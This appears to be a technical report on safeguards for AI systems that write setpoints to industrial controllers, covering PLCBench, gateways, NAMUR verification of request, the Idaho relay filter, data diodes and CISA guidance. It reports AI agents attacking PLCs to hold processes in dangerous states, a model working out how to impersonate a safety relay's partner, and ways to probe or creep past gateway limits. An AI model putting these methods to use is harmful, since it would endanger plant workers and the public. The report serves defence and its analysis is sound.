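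One model also noticed that a protective relay, the device that trips circuit breakers after an electrical fault, was repeatedly trying to contact a partner device on the network and getting no reply. The model recognised the relay as critical to safety and worked out how something posing as the partner might listen to it or even take control. The relay's network connection let the model get this far without breaking a coil or a contact. A plant that relies on a safety relay as its last protection should check that the relay has no network connection.

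Sixteen minutes leaves staff little time to respond, but that matters less when commands must pass through working limits. If an intruder took over the dosing plant's AI host in 16 minutes, the gateway would still hold dose changes to 10 mg/L a day.

### When an accepted write does no harm

Booz Allen's objectives included moving equipment, but moving a robotic arm is much easier than holding a chemical process in a dangerous state. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI agents can hold a process in such a state. It used four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, each connected to four simulated processes. The PLCs were real and ran their own control programs, while a computer calculated how the tanks and heaters would respond.

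Each of five AI models attempted all 16 combinations three times, for a total of 240 runs. In each run, the agent started with the PLC's network address, a description of the process, limited process readings and a harmful goal. It had to work out which protocol the PLC used and which of the PLC's values mattered. Each run was limited to one hour and 100 actions. The researchers judged the outcome from network recordings and the simulated process, and ignored the agents' own claims.

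| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 |
| Got the PLC to accept a write | 141 |
| Wrote to a value that the control loop uses | 137 |
| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful goal for 30 seconds | 75 |

All but one of the runs that could read from the PLC could also write to it, so these PLCs offered almost no separation between read and write access. Only 75 of the 141 runs with an accepted write (53%) ended in a sustained physical effect. A PLC may overwrite the new value in its next cycle, the control loop may counteract it, or the built-in protection may activate before the 30 seconds are up.

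How much protection the difficulty of the process offers depends on the model. GPT 5.5 reached the harmful goal in 38 of the 40 runs in which it wrote to a relevant value, while the other four models together reached it in 37 of 97 such runs. A plant should therefore not count this difficulty as a protective layer, because a better model can largely overcome it.

Obscure protocols were a similar obstacle. The agents read data in all 60 runs on the Siemens PLC and in 58 on the Schneider, but in only 12 each on the Beckhoff and the Mitsubishi. When the researchers ran the four processes on a software PLC with one common protocol, every run reached a relevant write. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that most attacks on industrial systems have failed mainly because the attackers didn't understand the process. It contrasts these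 with an attacker who understood refrigeration well enough to destroy compressors in an Israeli food plant by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide. In *PLCBench*, agents gained some of this knowledge by trying things and watching the results.

For three of the processes, the researchers repeated 90 runs with more detailed information about the process. The share of runs that turned a relevant write into a sustained effect rose from 44% to 64%. An AI optimiser needs detailed readings, so an intruder who takes over its host gets them along with any permission to write.

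The harmful goals also lay just outside what the PLCs' own protection covered:

| Simulated process | Harmful goal | Built-in protection | Relevant writes that led to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tank | Level above 85% | Recovery starts at 90% | 25 of 34 |
| Heated process | Temperature above 130 °C | Trip above 135 °C | 20 of 36 |
| Mixing and evaporation | Level above 85% and temperature above 60 °C | High-level recovery leaves the heater as it was | 19 of 34 |
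| Four connected tanks | Tank 3 above 85%, tank 4 between 45% and 60% | Lockout when an upper tank passes 95% | 11 of 33 |

The heated process has the same gap as the steam-heated tank, whose product spoils at 75 °C while its relay trips at 90 °C. A gateway that refused setpoints above 125 °C would cover part of this gap, but *PLCBench* had no gateway and the agents wrote straight to the PLC. Zhou and colleagues suggest limiting which values a session may change, rejecting changes that conflict with the state of the process, and keeping safety mechanisms off the interface that an attacker can write to, but they did not test any of these defences. Their experiment also did not include real equipment that could break, or operators who might have intervened.

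### Only one route to the controller

The agents in *PLCBench* needed only a network path to a PLC, and a gateway guards just one. On 19 August 2026, CISA, the FBI and other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs reachable from the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agencies worry that owners may not know their PLCs are exposed when a contractor has remote access. In the SANS survey, 44% of respondents named internet-accessible devices as an initial way in, up from 33% in 2025.

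The gateway therefore has to be the only network route to the controller. Engineers have to trace every cable, modem and wireless link to the PLC and either remove it or put it behind the gateway. They can still load new programs by plugging a laptop in at the PLC's cabinet, with the PLC's own switch in programming mode, and unplugging the laptop afterwards. Operators need a panel wired directly to the equipment so that they keep control if the gateway fails.

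Sending everything through one device makes that device a valuable target. At an event that MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* covered, Justin Chin of the security company Ping Identity argued for gateways because every transaction passes through them. That makes monitoring easier, but the SCADA gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory was so valuable to the model for much the same reason. A plant with 14 controllers could install 14 small gateways, so that an intruder who takes over one gets only one controller. The plant would then have to manage 14 keys and update 14 devices. If all the gateways run the same firmware, an intruder can use the same flaw to take over any others within reach, so separate gateways would mainly delay the attack.

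It is more effective to limit what each gateway can do. The gateway should hold no password for programming the PLC, and the PLC should accept changes from it to one setpoint only. Many old PLCs cannot restrict a sender in this way. The dosing plant could then replace the network cable between the gateway and the PLC with a pair of wires that carry a current between 4 and 20 mA. Suppose engineers program the PLC to interpret 4 mA as 80 mg/L and 20 mA as 120:

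current (mA) = 4 + 16 × (dose − 80) ÷ 40

The usual dose of 100 mg/L is then 12 mA, and 104 mg/L is 13.6 mA. If the current is outside the 4 to 20 mA range, the PLC treats it as a fault and returns to 100 mg/L. An intruder with complete control of the gateway could ignore the rate limit and set any dose between 80 and 120 mg/L, but could not request 11,100 mg/L, reprogram the PLC or change any other setpoint. However, each setpoint needs its own wires, which is practical for one dose but not for a refinery with thousands of setpoints. The scaling is also in the PLC's program, so this arrangement does not protect against someone who reaches the PLC by another route.

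For that case the plant needs protection that no network can reach, such as a pH sensor in the treated water whose trip amplifier operates a relay that cuts the pump's power. Large plants cannot do this for every hazard because their safety systems have many conditions to check, so they use programmable safety controllers like those at the Saudi plant. But they can also add hardwired protection against the few events that would do the most harm.

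Simple wiring can even deal with some combinations of conditions. In the mixing process in *PLCBench*, the danger is a high level together with a high temperature. An engineer could connect two switches in parallel to the coil of a relay: a level switch that opens above 85% and a thermal switch that opens above 60 °C. Current reaches the coil as long as either switch is closed, so the relay trips only when both limits are exceeded. A fault is more likely to disable this arrangement than a single switch, because the relay will never trip if either switch sticks closed. Technicians would have to test both regularly.

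## Two designs for checking commands: NAMUR Open Architecture and a relay filter from Idaho

NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) is a scheme for adding optimisation software to chemical works and similar plants. It includes two of the defences that Zhou and colleagues suggested: limits on which values a sender may change, and checks against the state of the process. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industry, develops the scheme with ZVEI, a German association of electrical manufacturers. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has built a device with a narrower purpose, filtering commands to equipment in the power grid.

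### A way out for data and a way back for requests

NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) adds a second communication channel beside a plant's existing control system. The channel carries data to monitoring and optimisation software, so the plant can add such software without changing its controllers or the rest of its automation.

NAMUR Open Architecture has three domains. Core process control contains the sensors, PLCs and DCS. Plant-specific monitoring and optimisation belongs to the plant's owner, who uses it as a buffer to control what enters and leaves core process control. Central monitoring and optimisation covers several plants and may run in a cloud. An AI optimiser belongs in one of the two optimisation domains.

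NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* gives the titles and dates of the main recommendations:

| Recommendation | Title | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NE 175 | NOA Concept | 9 July 2020 |
| NE 177 | NOA Security Zones and Security Gateway | 8 April 2021 |
| NE 178 | NOA Verification of Request | 10 March 2025 |

NE 177 covers the outgoing path. According to NAMUR's *NE 177 is newly published* (2021), it defines one security zone for core control and two for optimisation software, one on the premises and one off. It sets two levels of protection, Basic and Extended, and specifies that data flow out of core control with no path back. One way to achieve this is a data diode, a device built so that data can travel in only one direction.

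NAMUR published NE 178, its recommendation for sending requests back to the controllers, almost five years after the NAMUR Open Architecture concept. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* reproduces the abstract. Software outside core control sends a request, and a series of checks determines whether it reaches the controllers. The process should be highly automated and not endanger the plant's safety or availability.

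### One request, step by step

Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) write in *An Edge-Native Industrial Verification of Request System for Secure and Plausible Control* that NE 178 names the steps but does not specify how to carry them out. They built a working version for a laboratory plant made of interchangeable modules. Their example is a request to run the stirring motor in module HC10 at 700 revolutions per minute (rpm).

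| Step | What the system does | Rule or result for the stirrer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authentication and authorisation | Checks the sender's certificate, password and role | Administrators may change motor speed, ordinary operators may not |
| 2. Request verification | Checks that the request is complete | It needs a description, a priority, a parameter and a new value |
| 3. Mapping | Finds the controller value that the request refers to | "Motor speed configuration" in HC10 becomes the motor's speed setpoint |
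| 4. Propagation | Stores the request in a queue | Higher priorities go first |
| 5. Acceptance | Checks that the plant is ready | The plant must be available and idle, with no warnings and key staff present |
| 6. Mapping verification | Calculates the final setpoint and checks it | At most 2,000 rpm |

The sender doesn't need to know which PLC holds the speed setpoint, because the mapping step translates the request. This step also works like the dosing gateway's list of tags, since the system rejects any type of change for which the plant's engineers have not written a rule. The abstract of NE 178 lists keeping the plant's internal design secret as an aim, and feedback to the sender should not reveal it either. In the out-of-range test, the system reported only that the request had failed mapping verification. This hides the limit from a casual intruder, but one with valid credentials could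 find it to within 1 rpm in 14 requests by repeatedly halving the interval between 700 and 10,000 rpm.

The range check comes last because a request may be relative, for example "30% faster", and the system must calculate the new setpoint before comparing it with the limit. Four such requests would take the motor from 700 to 910, 1,183, 1,538 and finally 1,999 rpm, just inside the limit. The sample rules that Zhao and colleagues publish have no rate limit or cumulative limit to prevent this.

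They have no lower limit either, so a request for 0 rpm would satisfy the range rule. In a reactor that relies on stirring to carry heat to its cooling jacket, stopping the motor could be more dangerous than running it too fast.

Zhao and colleagues don't describe any check on the age of a request. In their published example, the request is timestamped more than 13 minutes before the system's acknowledgement. An operator probably typed the time by hand, but the dosing gateway would have rejected the message for being more than 60 seconds old. Requests can also wait in the queue, which survives a power failure. The last two steps reduce the danger of acting on an old request because they run after the request leaves the queue and use current plant readings.

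If one request changes several setpoints, the system must apply all of the changes or none. Suppose a recipe needs one part of material A to three parts of material B, and the optimiser requests more of both. If the system accepted the change for A but rejected the one for B, each setpoint would be within its range but the mixture would be wrong.

Some commands, such as those to a valve that can only be open or closed, have no range to check. In *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept using Pro-Active Asset Administration*, Pakala and Diedrich (2024) built a prototype for a water tank, based on a description of the draft of NE 178. Outside software can ask the plant to close the tank's fill valve. The system refuses if the water level is below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum, in case the supply never returns. This checks the command against the state of the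 process, as Zhou and colleagues proposed, so it is only as reliable as the level sensor.

### Who writes the rules and who can refuse

In Pakala and Diedrich's account, the plant owner rather than the supplier of the AI system writes the rules. In their prototype, outside software can make only two types of request, to open the filling valve or to close it. The owner can add or delete request types, or deny a type to a particular sender.

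Two servers handle each request. The first receives it and checks the sender. The second finds the matching controller value, reads the state of the plant and makes the change. Either server can refuse the request. The sender never communicates directly with the second server, so an intruder who takes over the optimiser still has to get through both.

Neither prototype requires an operator to approve each request. Pakala and Diedrich report that NE 178 calls for automating the acceptance step and avoiding human intervention. The automated step can still reject a request if the staff who should supervise the change are absent. Zhao and colleagues' version checks this with a single true-or-false value read from the plant. Someone can be present without having seen the request, so this check offers less protection than the human in the loop that CISA and its partners prefer. A plant could add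 approval for certain changes as another acceptance condition, but an optimiser that sends requests every few minutes would then have to wait for each approval.

The conditions also have to suit the plant. The sample rule that the plant must be idle works for a module that changes recipes between batches, but it would block every request at a waterworks that runs day and night.

Another recommendation, NE 194, includes some of the checks these prototypes lack. NAMUR describes it as a standard interface through which outside optimisers connect to a plant's control system. The control system checks the values it receives against configurable limits, including limits on how fast the values change. It also checks "freeze times", presumably to catch a value that has stopped updating. A watchdog monitors the optimiser, and the plant's engineers define what happens when the optimiser switches off.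 With NE 178 in front of the control system and NE 194 inside it, a plant would have most of the dosing gateway's checks. Control engineers would manage the NE 194 checks, but someone who reprogrammed the control system could remove them.

### Hardware, software and products

NAMUR's published summaries of NE 177 and NE 178 describe what the functions must do without requiring particular hardware. Even the one-way path can be implemented in software. Zhao and colleagues cite one design that uses an industrial messaging standard and another that uses software to divide a computer into partitions. They warn that strict one-way flow is difficult to enforce with the messaging design.

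Their own checks are Python programs in five containers, or isolated software packages, which all run on one industrial PC to save hardware and simplify maintenance. They criticise an earlier design by Grüner and Trosten for placing the checks in Microsoft's Azure cloud and spreading them over several devices, because this exposes the checks to more attacks and makes them harder to maintain.

Running all six steps on a single PC makes them less independent, because containers on one machine normally share the core of its operating system. An intruder who breaks out of one container could reach every step. One program on this PC both reads the plant's data and writes the approved setpoints, so an intruder who controlled it could write a value that no step had checked. The design also allows an optimiser to run on the same PC and skip the first step, on the grounds that only the system's manager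 can install it. This restriction protects against an impostor but not against a trusted optimiser that goes wrong or that an intruder takes over.

Zhao and colleagues tested eight cases, and the system behaved as intended in all of them. The cases were the valid request for 700 rpm, an empty queue, and six requests the system should refuse, including one from an unknown user and one for an excessive value. Operators sent the requests by hand because the connection to a cloud optimiser was not ready, and nobody tried to break in. The results show that the steps can work together on modest equipment, but they are little evidence of how the system would handle an optimiser that probes the limits for weeks, as the agents in *Narrow and Deep* did on a smaller scale.

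Industrial use is at an early stage. Zhao and colleagues write that industry has not yet fully put verification of request into practice, although they mention proprietary products from ABB and Emerson. Zhao belongs to the joint NAMUR and ZVEI group on the subject, so he is well placed to know but not independent. Products for the outgoing path are easier to find. Beckhoff, for example, offers a small industrial computer that reads extra data from field instruments through a separate channel. The industrial networking association PI is still recruiting specialists for a new working group, and its *Call for Experts* lists containers and virtualisation among the desired skills, which suggests that many future versions will also be software.

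### The Idaho device

Protective relays, which are different from the safety relay on the steam-heated tank, trip a grid's circuit breakers. Modern ones are small computers, and utilities connect them to networks to read data and change settings. An intruder who changes the settings could stop a relay from tripping a breaker when a line fails, or make it trip one when nothing is wrong.

To prevent this, Idaho National Laboratory and the company Visgence developed the Constrained Cyber Communication Device (C3D), which sits in the communication line to the relay. The patent application *Constraining Communication Between Devices* (Bukowski and Gentle, 2024) describes two ports joined by logic with two states. In the permissive state, signals from the equipment on one port pass through to the equipment on the other. In the constrained state, remote users cannot change the relay's configuration,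 software or firmware, but operation and monitoring continue, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Protective Relay Permissive Communication* (2023).

Such a rule is easy to apply because the device blocks all changes of that kind without judging whether a new setting is sensible. According to the laboratory's licensing notice, the device can also restrict communication at any level, including the physical connection.

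The laboratory also makes the more ambitious claim that the device reviews individual commands and filters out malicious ones by itself, but its public descriptions do not explain how the device recognises them. The project also produced a Master State Estimator, which combines network and grid information to report the condition of a substation. The estimator would be well suited to guiding the filter's decisions, but the laboratory does not say whether it controls the filter.

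Idaho National Laboratory's *New technology shows promise in detecting, blocking grid cyberattacks* (2021) describes the main test, held at the laboratory's test range. Researchers built a mobile substation 36 feet (11 metres) long, connected it to a full-scale grid test bed and made a series of remote access attempts. When they sent the relays a command for a sudden power spike, the device blocked it and alerted the operators. The equipment was realistic, but the account is a press release from the developers. It omits how many commands they tried, whether they attacked the device itself, and how often the device blocked legitimate commands, which matters because a grid operator may need to open a breaker at once.

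*SNC Partners with Idaho National Laboratory to Provide Enhanced Grid Cybersecurity* (Sierra Nevada Corporation, 2022) announced in March 2022 that the company, a US defence contractor, would combine the device with its own product, Binary Armor, which lets only pre-approved messages reach industrial equipment. The company had already sold Binary Armor to the US Department of Defense and other government customers. It obtained an exclusive licence that year, according to *More than 150 Idaho technologies licensed in 2022* (Hansen, 2023). The laboratory's project flyer lists a field-ready version for the Western Area Power Administration, a federal electricity supplier, as a desired outcome. The licence and a workshop at that agency do not show that the device has been used in operation at a utility.

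### How they compare with the dosing gateway

| | Dosing gateway (invented) | Zhao and colleagues' prototype | Idaho device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted commands | One setpoint | Types of change that have a rule | Operation and monitoring, when constrained |
| Check on the value | Range, rate and 24-hour total | Upper limit in the stirrer example | Blocked a power-spike command, method unpublished |
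| Check on the plant's state | None | Ready, idle, no warnings, staff present | Unclear |
| Where the checks run | Signed firmware or an FPGA | Software on one industrial PC | A separate device in the relay's communication line |
| How the rules change | Key switch on the gateway | Edited files | Unpublished |

All three restrict the kinds of command that can pass, which is the check that needs the least knowledge of the process. Only Zhao and colleagues' prototype clearly takes the state of the plant into account. The dosing gateway could do the same by refusing any change while an independent pH alarm is active.

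None of the three has a physical trip built in. The dosing plant has a separate relay that can cut the pump's power if the gateway fails. A plant that uses NOA relies on whatever safety system it already has. In Idaho's design, the protective relay behind the filter does the tripping. If the filter stops working, the relay can still open the breaker based on its own measurements, provided nobody has altered its settings. The filter therefore protects the relay, which is the last layer of safety, from tampering, while the dosing gateway reduces how often the plant needs its own relay.

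The prototypes are weakest where someone can change the rules. Zhao and colleagues provide a tool for editing rule files, which helps plants that change recipes often, but they describe no physical switch to prevent remote edits. Anyone with sufficient access to the PC could replace 2,000 rpm with 20,000. Keeping the rules on the plant's side of the boundary stops the AI supplier from changing them in the ordinary course of its work, but not an intruder who has reached that side.

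A key switch like the dosing gateway's would fix this. A plant could also use the Idaho filter's constrained state on the connection from the engineering workstation to the PLC, which the gateway does not cover. A filter there could pass readings and block new programs until a technician at the cabinet turned a physical switch to the permissive state.

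## One-way data flow and the case against letting AI write

The designs described so far let an AI system's requests reach the controllers after some checks. A plant can instead send data out to the AI system and build no path back in. The AI system then advises people, who decide what to change.

The case for one-way data flow starts with how much has to go right at a gateway. At the dosing plant, engineers have to choose the right limits, the signing key has to stay secret, and the code that reads incoming messages must have no exploitable bug. Even if all of this works, an intruder on the AI host can raise the dose to 120 mg/L in just over a day. Without an inbound path, the intruder cannot change the dose from there, and a faulty model can only give bad advice. The engineers also don't have to predict how attackers will improve. That is an advantage now that AI models, in Booz Allen's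 tests, can get from the edge of an unfamiliar industrial network to its control zone in 16 minutes.

### How a data diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two fibres, one for each direction. The equipment at each end has a transmitter, usually a laser or a light-emitting diode, and a detector that turns light into an electrical signal. In a data diode, the plant's side has only a transmitter, the AI system's side has only a detector, and a single fibre joins them.

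To send a message into the plant, an intruder would need a light source on the AI system's side and a light sensor on the plant's side, and neither exists. Software can only use the circuits it runs on, so a bug, a stolen password or a malicious update cannot reverse the flow. A firewall can also block all incoming traffic, but its ports work in both directions, so anyone who changes its rules can let traffic in.

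Some diodes do have a light detector on the plant side. Standard network transmitters often won't send unless they detect incoming light, so people who build diodes from standard parts may shine a spare transmitter into the plant-side detector. Someone with access to the cabinet could instead connect a return fibre to that detector. Some vendors also sell "one-way" gateways that enforce the direction in software. A buyer should therefore ask which components are physically missing, and check that the two halves don't share a management network that bypasses the fibre.

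A diode does not keep the plant's data secret. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners warn that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers design more targeted attacks.

### Protocols that expect a reply

Most network protocols need traffic in both directions, so they do not work across a diode. A Modbus client requests a reading from a PLC and waits for the reply. A TCP connection, which carries most network traffic, does not open until both computers have exchanged messages.

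The usual solution is to put a server on each side. The plant-side server requests readings from the PLC and receives the replies in the normal way. It then copies the values into packets that need no acknowledgement and sends them through the fibre. The server on the other side stores them in a database, which the AI host can query as often as needed without any of its queries reaching the PLC.

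The receiving server cannot request a lost packet again, so the sender has to allow for losses in advance. Suppose a plant sends 1,000 readings a second, one per packet, and the link loses one packet in 10,000, or 8,640 readings a day. If the sender transmits every packet twice and the losses are independent, the plant loses less than one reading a day, but the traffic doubles. Alternatively, the sender can follow every ten packets with an eleventh that combines their contents, which lets the receiver rebuild any one missing packet. This adds only 10% more traffic but leaves about five groups a day with a gap.

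Losses often come in bursts, for example when the receiving server is briefly overloaded, so the sender should space the copies apart. Serial numbers let the receiver detect remaining gaps. A regular heartbeat shows that the link still works, but if it stops, the receiving server cannot alert the plant, so someone has to phone.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

In the December 2025 guidance, the agencies first ask owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job without AI. They stop short of recommending that every plant exclude AI from control. For plants that go ahead with AI, several of the recommendations are relevant to write access. The right-hand column applies them to the invented dosing plant.

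| Recommendation | At the dosing plant |
|---|---|
| Push data out, without giving the AI system persistent access to the OT network | A plant server sends readings to the AI host, which has no login at the plant |
| Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop | An operator approves each change of dose |
| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | The PLC returns to 100 mg/L if the water's pH stays outside its target for an hour |
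| Log the AI system under its own identity | The log distinguishes the AI system's changes from an operator's |
| Plan how to bypass or replace the AI system | Operators practise running the plant at a fixed dose |

The agencies recommend "push-based or brokered architectures". In a push-based design, only a computer inside the plant can open a connection to the AI host. In a brokered design, an intermediate server passes on the data. Both are weaker than a diode, because an ordinary connection carries data both ways, whichever side opened it. An intruder on the AI host could answer the plant's computer with a malformed reply that exploits a bug in its network software. For data that has to reach business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and staging buffers that the plant audits, but they don't specify hardware.

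The agencies give two reasons for limiting active control: safety and latency. Latency matters if an AI system adjusts a valve many times a second, but hardly at all if it changes a setpoint every 15 minutes. The safety reason applies in both cases. The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Where an AI system does update control logic, the guidance suggests safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or state changes that bring in a person. A gateway's range limit could serve as such a threshold. But the guidance does not prescribe a hardware gateway for setpoints, so a plant could follow it by setting limits in ordinary software.

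The guidance is also voluntary and overrides no existing law. The US National Security Agency, which co-wrote it, uses softer wording in its summary (NSA, 2025), advising owners to push data to a separate AI system "where appropriate" and to include a human in critical decisions.

The recommendation to fall back on traditional automation or manual control assumes that the plant can still run that way. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports a SANS survey of 696 industrial practitioners, in which only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours. 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know. The question was about losing centralised SCADA or DCS control, which is much worse than losing an optimiser. A PLC that holds a default dose needs no manual control, so for most plants returning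 to ordinary automation is more realistic than manual control.

### What the zero-trust guidance adds

Zero trust is an approach to security in which no user or device gets access merely because it is on the network, and defenders assume that an intruder has broken in. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA wrote with four other US departments and agencies and published on 29 April 2026, applies the approach to industrial equipment in general. It describes operational technology (OT) traffic as "primarily unidirectional", meaning that plants push data out and keep inbound connections to a minimum. It lists data diodes among the tools for dividing a network, along with firewalls and secure gateways.

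They also recommend read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. On a PLC that supports them, these permissions would confine the dosing plant's gateway to its one setpoint.

The guidance also warns that people can bridge air gaps, the physical separations between networks, and that removable media are a significant way into isolated plants. A plant behind a diode still needs software updates and new recipes, and somebody often carries them in on a USB drive. CISA and its co-authors recommend verifying the signatures on such files, restricting who may use the drives and, where feasible, opening the files first in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

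Their advice that access controls must never stop staff from acting in an emergency supports the case for a separate operator panel. A plant with a diode or a gateway therefore needs documented ways for operators to take over that do not depend on either.

### What plants are doing

Many plants already let AI write to control systems. In the separate SANS survey on threats from AI, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026). AI could write to control systems in 26% of operational deployments, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. Most of the deployments that could write did so through a cloud connection, so the inbound path also depended on a cloud company's security.

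These percentages are hard to turn into a number of plants. The 37% includes pilots, while the 26% covers only operational deployments. Neither the article nor the announcement, SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), gives the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. The 696 practitioners answered a different survey. SANS presented the results with a product marketing director from OPSWAT, a security company, at a sponsored webcast. The finding that many respondents don't know whether their AI system can write is still worrying, because operators who don't know a write path exists can't decide to close it.

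Only 11.9% of respondents to a Takepoint Research survey had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation, according to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026). Nozomi and another security vendor sponsored the survey, and both sell products to plants that are worried about security.

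Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI threats, recommends checking an AI system's setpoints against equipment specifications, as control systems already do for operators' entries. He would also add checks between the AI system and the controller, including limits on the rate of change and a person's approval for anything related to safety. This advice leaves the write path in place, so it is closer to a gateway than to a diode, although Help Net Security does not report that he recommends running the checks in hardware.

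A diode at the plant's boundary would also fail to separate some AI systems from the controllers. Food Engineering reports that vendors are now embedding AI in DCS and SCADA products, which puts it on the same side of the diode as the controllers. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. They advise owners to ask vendors whether the product can run on the premises and to insist on being able to switch off the AI features.

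### What a plant gives up

A one-way design gives up closed-loop control, in which the AI system measures the effect of each change and adjusts again without waiting for a person. Some working plants report savings from it. How much a plant loses by putting a person in the loop depends on how quickly conditions change.

Suppose the optimiser at the dosing plant recommends a new dose every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. If an operator needs two minutes to read each recommendation, judge it and enter the value, one setpoint takes 3.2 hours a day. Ten setpoints would take 32 hours of work a day. The plant would have to adjust them less often, and most of the benefit would disappear if the incoming water's acidity changes within minutes.

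If the acidity changes over days, one adjustment per shift is enough, and the plant loses very little. The gateway's limits further reduce the advantage of letting the AI system write. Its cumulative limit of 10 mg/L a day allows at most ten changes of 1 mg/L, which an operator could enter by hand in 20 minutes. A plant whose operators need such strict limits to feel safe may not need to let the AI system write at all. The argument for a write path is stronger at plants with many setpoints and fast disturbances, where the limits can be wide without being dangerous.

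Manual entry also keeps operators in practice. In the survey of 696 practitioners, 68% said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk, Help Net Security reports. A plant that automates routine adjustments gives newer staff fewer chances to learn from those veterans.

### The operator as a return path

An AI system can still influence the PLC through the operator after the network path is removed. If its screen shows "set dose to 118 mg/L" and the operator types 118, the command reaches the PLC under the operator's credentials, without passing the gateway's checks on rate, cumulative change or age. An operator's permitted range is usually wider than an AI system's, so an intruder who controls the screen may be able to cause larger changes through a trusting operator than through a gateway.

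The intruder can also make the recommendation look reasonable by displaying false readings and a plausible explanation next to it, so the operator needs evidence from outside the AI system. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses. At the dosing plant, an operator could test a water sample with a handheld pH meter before accepting an unusually high dose.

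Retyping also introduces errors. If one entry in 1,000 has a typing error, 96 entries a day produce an error about every ten days. Most would be harmless, but the 11,100 entered at Oldsmar may have been a typing error. The log would also record the change under the operator's name, so unless the operator marks it as suggested by the AI system, the log would not follow the agencies' advice to record AI decisions separately.

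The agencies suggest handling recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. According to the zero-trust guidance, such a process typically involves engineering, safety, operational and maintenance reviews, formal authorisation by management, and a full backup before and after the change. That suits a proposal to widen the permitted dose range, but nobody would do it for a change from 100 to 104 mg/L. Plants generally leave changes within the approved range to the operator, so routine advice from an AI system would not go through this process, and the operator's attention would be the only protection against a bad recommendation.

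A better solution is to check the value however it arrives. The plant could provide a separate entry field for AI recommendations, and the gateway would apply its limits on range, rate and cumulative change to values entered there. Operators would keep a second field with wider limits for their own decisions. An operator could still type the AI system's number into the wrong field, but would have to do so deliberately.

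Food Engineering describes well-meaning employees who don't wait for an official AI system and experiment with public tools such as ChatGPT to make control systems perform better. A diode can't prevent this, and only limits at the controller or the equipment apply to whatever the employees then type into the control system.

### Separate inbound devices

A plant that wants automatic adjustment can keep the diode for outgoing data and add a separate device for incoming requests. NAMUR's verification of request follows this pattern. The inbound device can be very simple because it does not have to carry readings, software updates or anything else. The possible arrangements leave an intruder on the AI host with different powers:

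| Inbound path | What the intruder can do | What the plant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | Give bad advice | Automatic adjustment |
| A cable that a key switch connects for ten minutes a day | Send anything the link accepts during those minutes | Adjustment at other times |
| A second diode, facing inward | Send anything the receiving program accepts | Direct replies to requests |
| A second diode followed by a gateway | Change the dose within the gateway's limits | Direct replies, and changes beyond the limits |

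The switched cable is connected for 0.7% of the day, which helps against an attacker who scans the network while it is disconnected. An intruder who already controls the AI host can wait for the key to turn.

Two diodes facing in opposite directions between the same two computers would only recreate an ordinary fibre link, which already consists of two one-way channels. The agents in *PLCBench* learned to control their processes by sending commands and watching the effects, and an intruder could do the same by using one diode to send and the other to watch. Each diode restricts the direction of the data but not its content, so the inward one would carry 11,100 just as it would carry 104. It would also carry a malformed message that takes over the receiving program.

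Separating the two paths does help if they connect to different equipment in the plant. The outgoing diode can start at a server that only collects readings, and the incoming diode can end at a gateway that accepts a single type of message. An intruder who took over the gateway would have no direct way to use the outgoing link unless the two devices could communicate through the plant's network. The gateway still has to make every check described for the dosing plant.

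Without direct replies, the AI system does not learn immediately that the gateway has refused a request. The plant can include each refusal in the outgoing data, with the request's serial number, and the AI system should send nothing further until the result appears. If readings cross the diode once a minute, waiting for the result delays the next request by up to a minute, which hardly matters when the gateway allows only one change every 15 minutes.

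The gateway can then connect to the PLC through the pair of 4 to 20 mA wires described earlier. It needs no network connection to the PLC, since the plant-side server reads back the setpoint and reports it through the outgoing diode. This keeps most of the benefit of closed-loop control for a plant with one or two setpoints that need frequent adjustment. A plant with too many setpoints for such wiring must either trust a networked gateway or limit the AI system to giving advice.

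## AI systems that change setpoints in working plants

Several working plants let an AI system write to the controls without a hardware gateway. They rely on software limits and their existing protections, and some have reported good results for years.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Managers decided whether to follow the recommendations, and the cooling systems used around 40% less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But operators said that following the recommendations took too much effort. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced that the system was changing the settings itself in several data centres.

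Every five minutes, the cloud-based system reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the one predicted to use the least energy within its safety constraints. A person approving each choice by hand would have to do so 288 times a day.

Google checks each action the AI chooses twice. In the cloud, the system discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against a list of constraints written by the data centre's operators. The local control system then checks the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out. An intruder who took over the cloud system could delete the first list but would still be limited by the second. The two lists give less protection against a mistake about the equipment, because the operators may well write the same wrong number in both.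 The confidence estimate helps in unfamiliar conditions, but an intruder could switch it off because it comes from the AI system itself.

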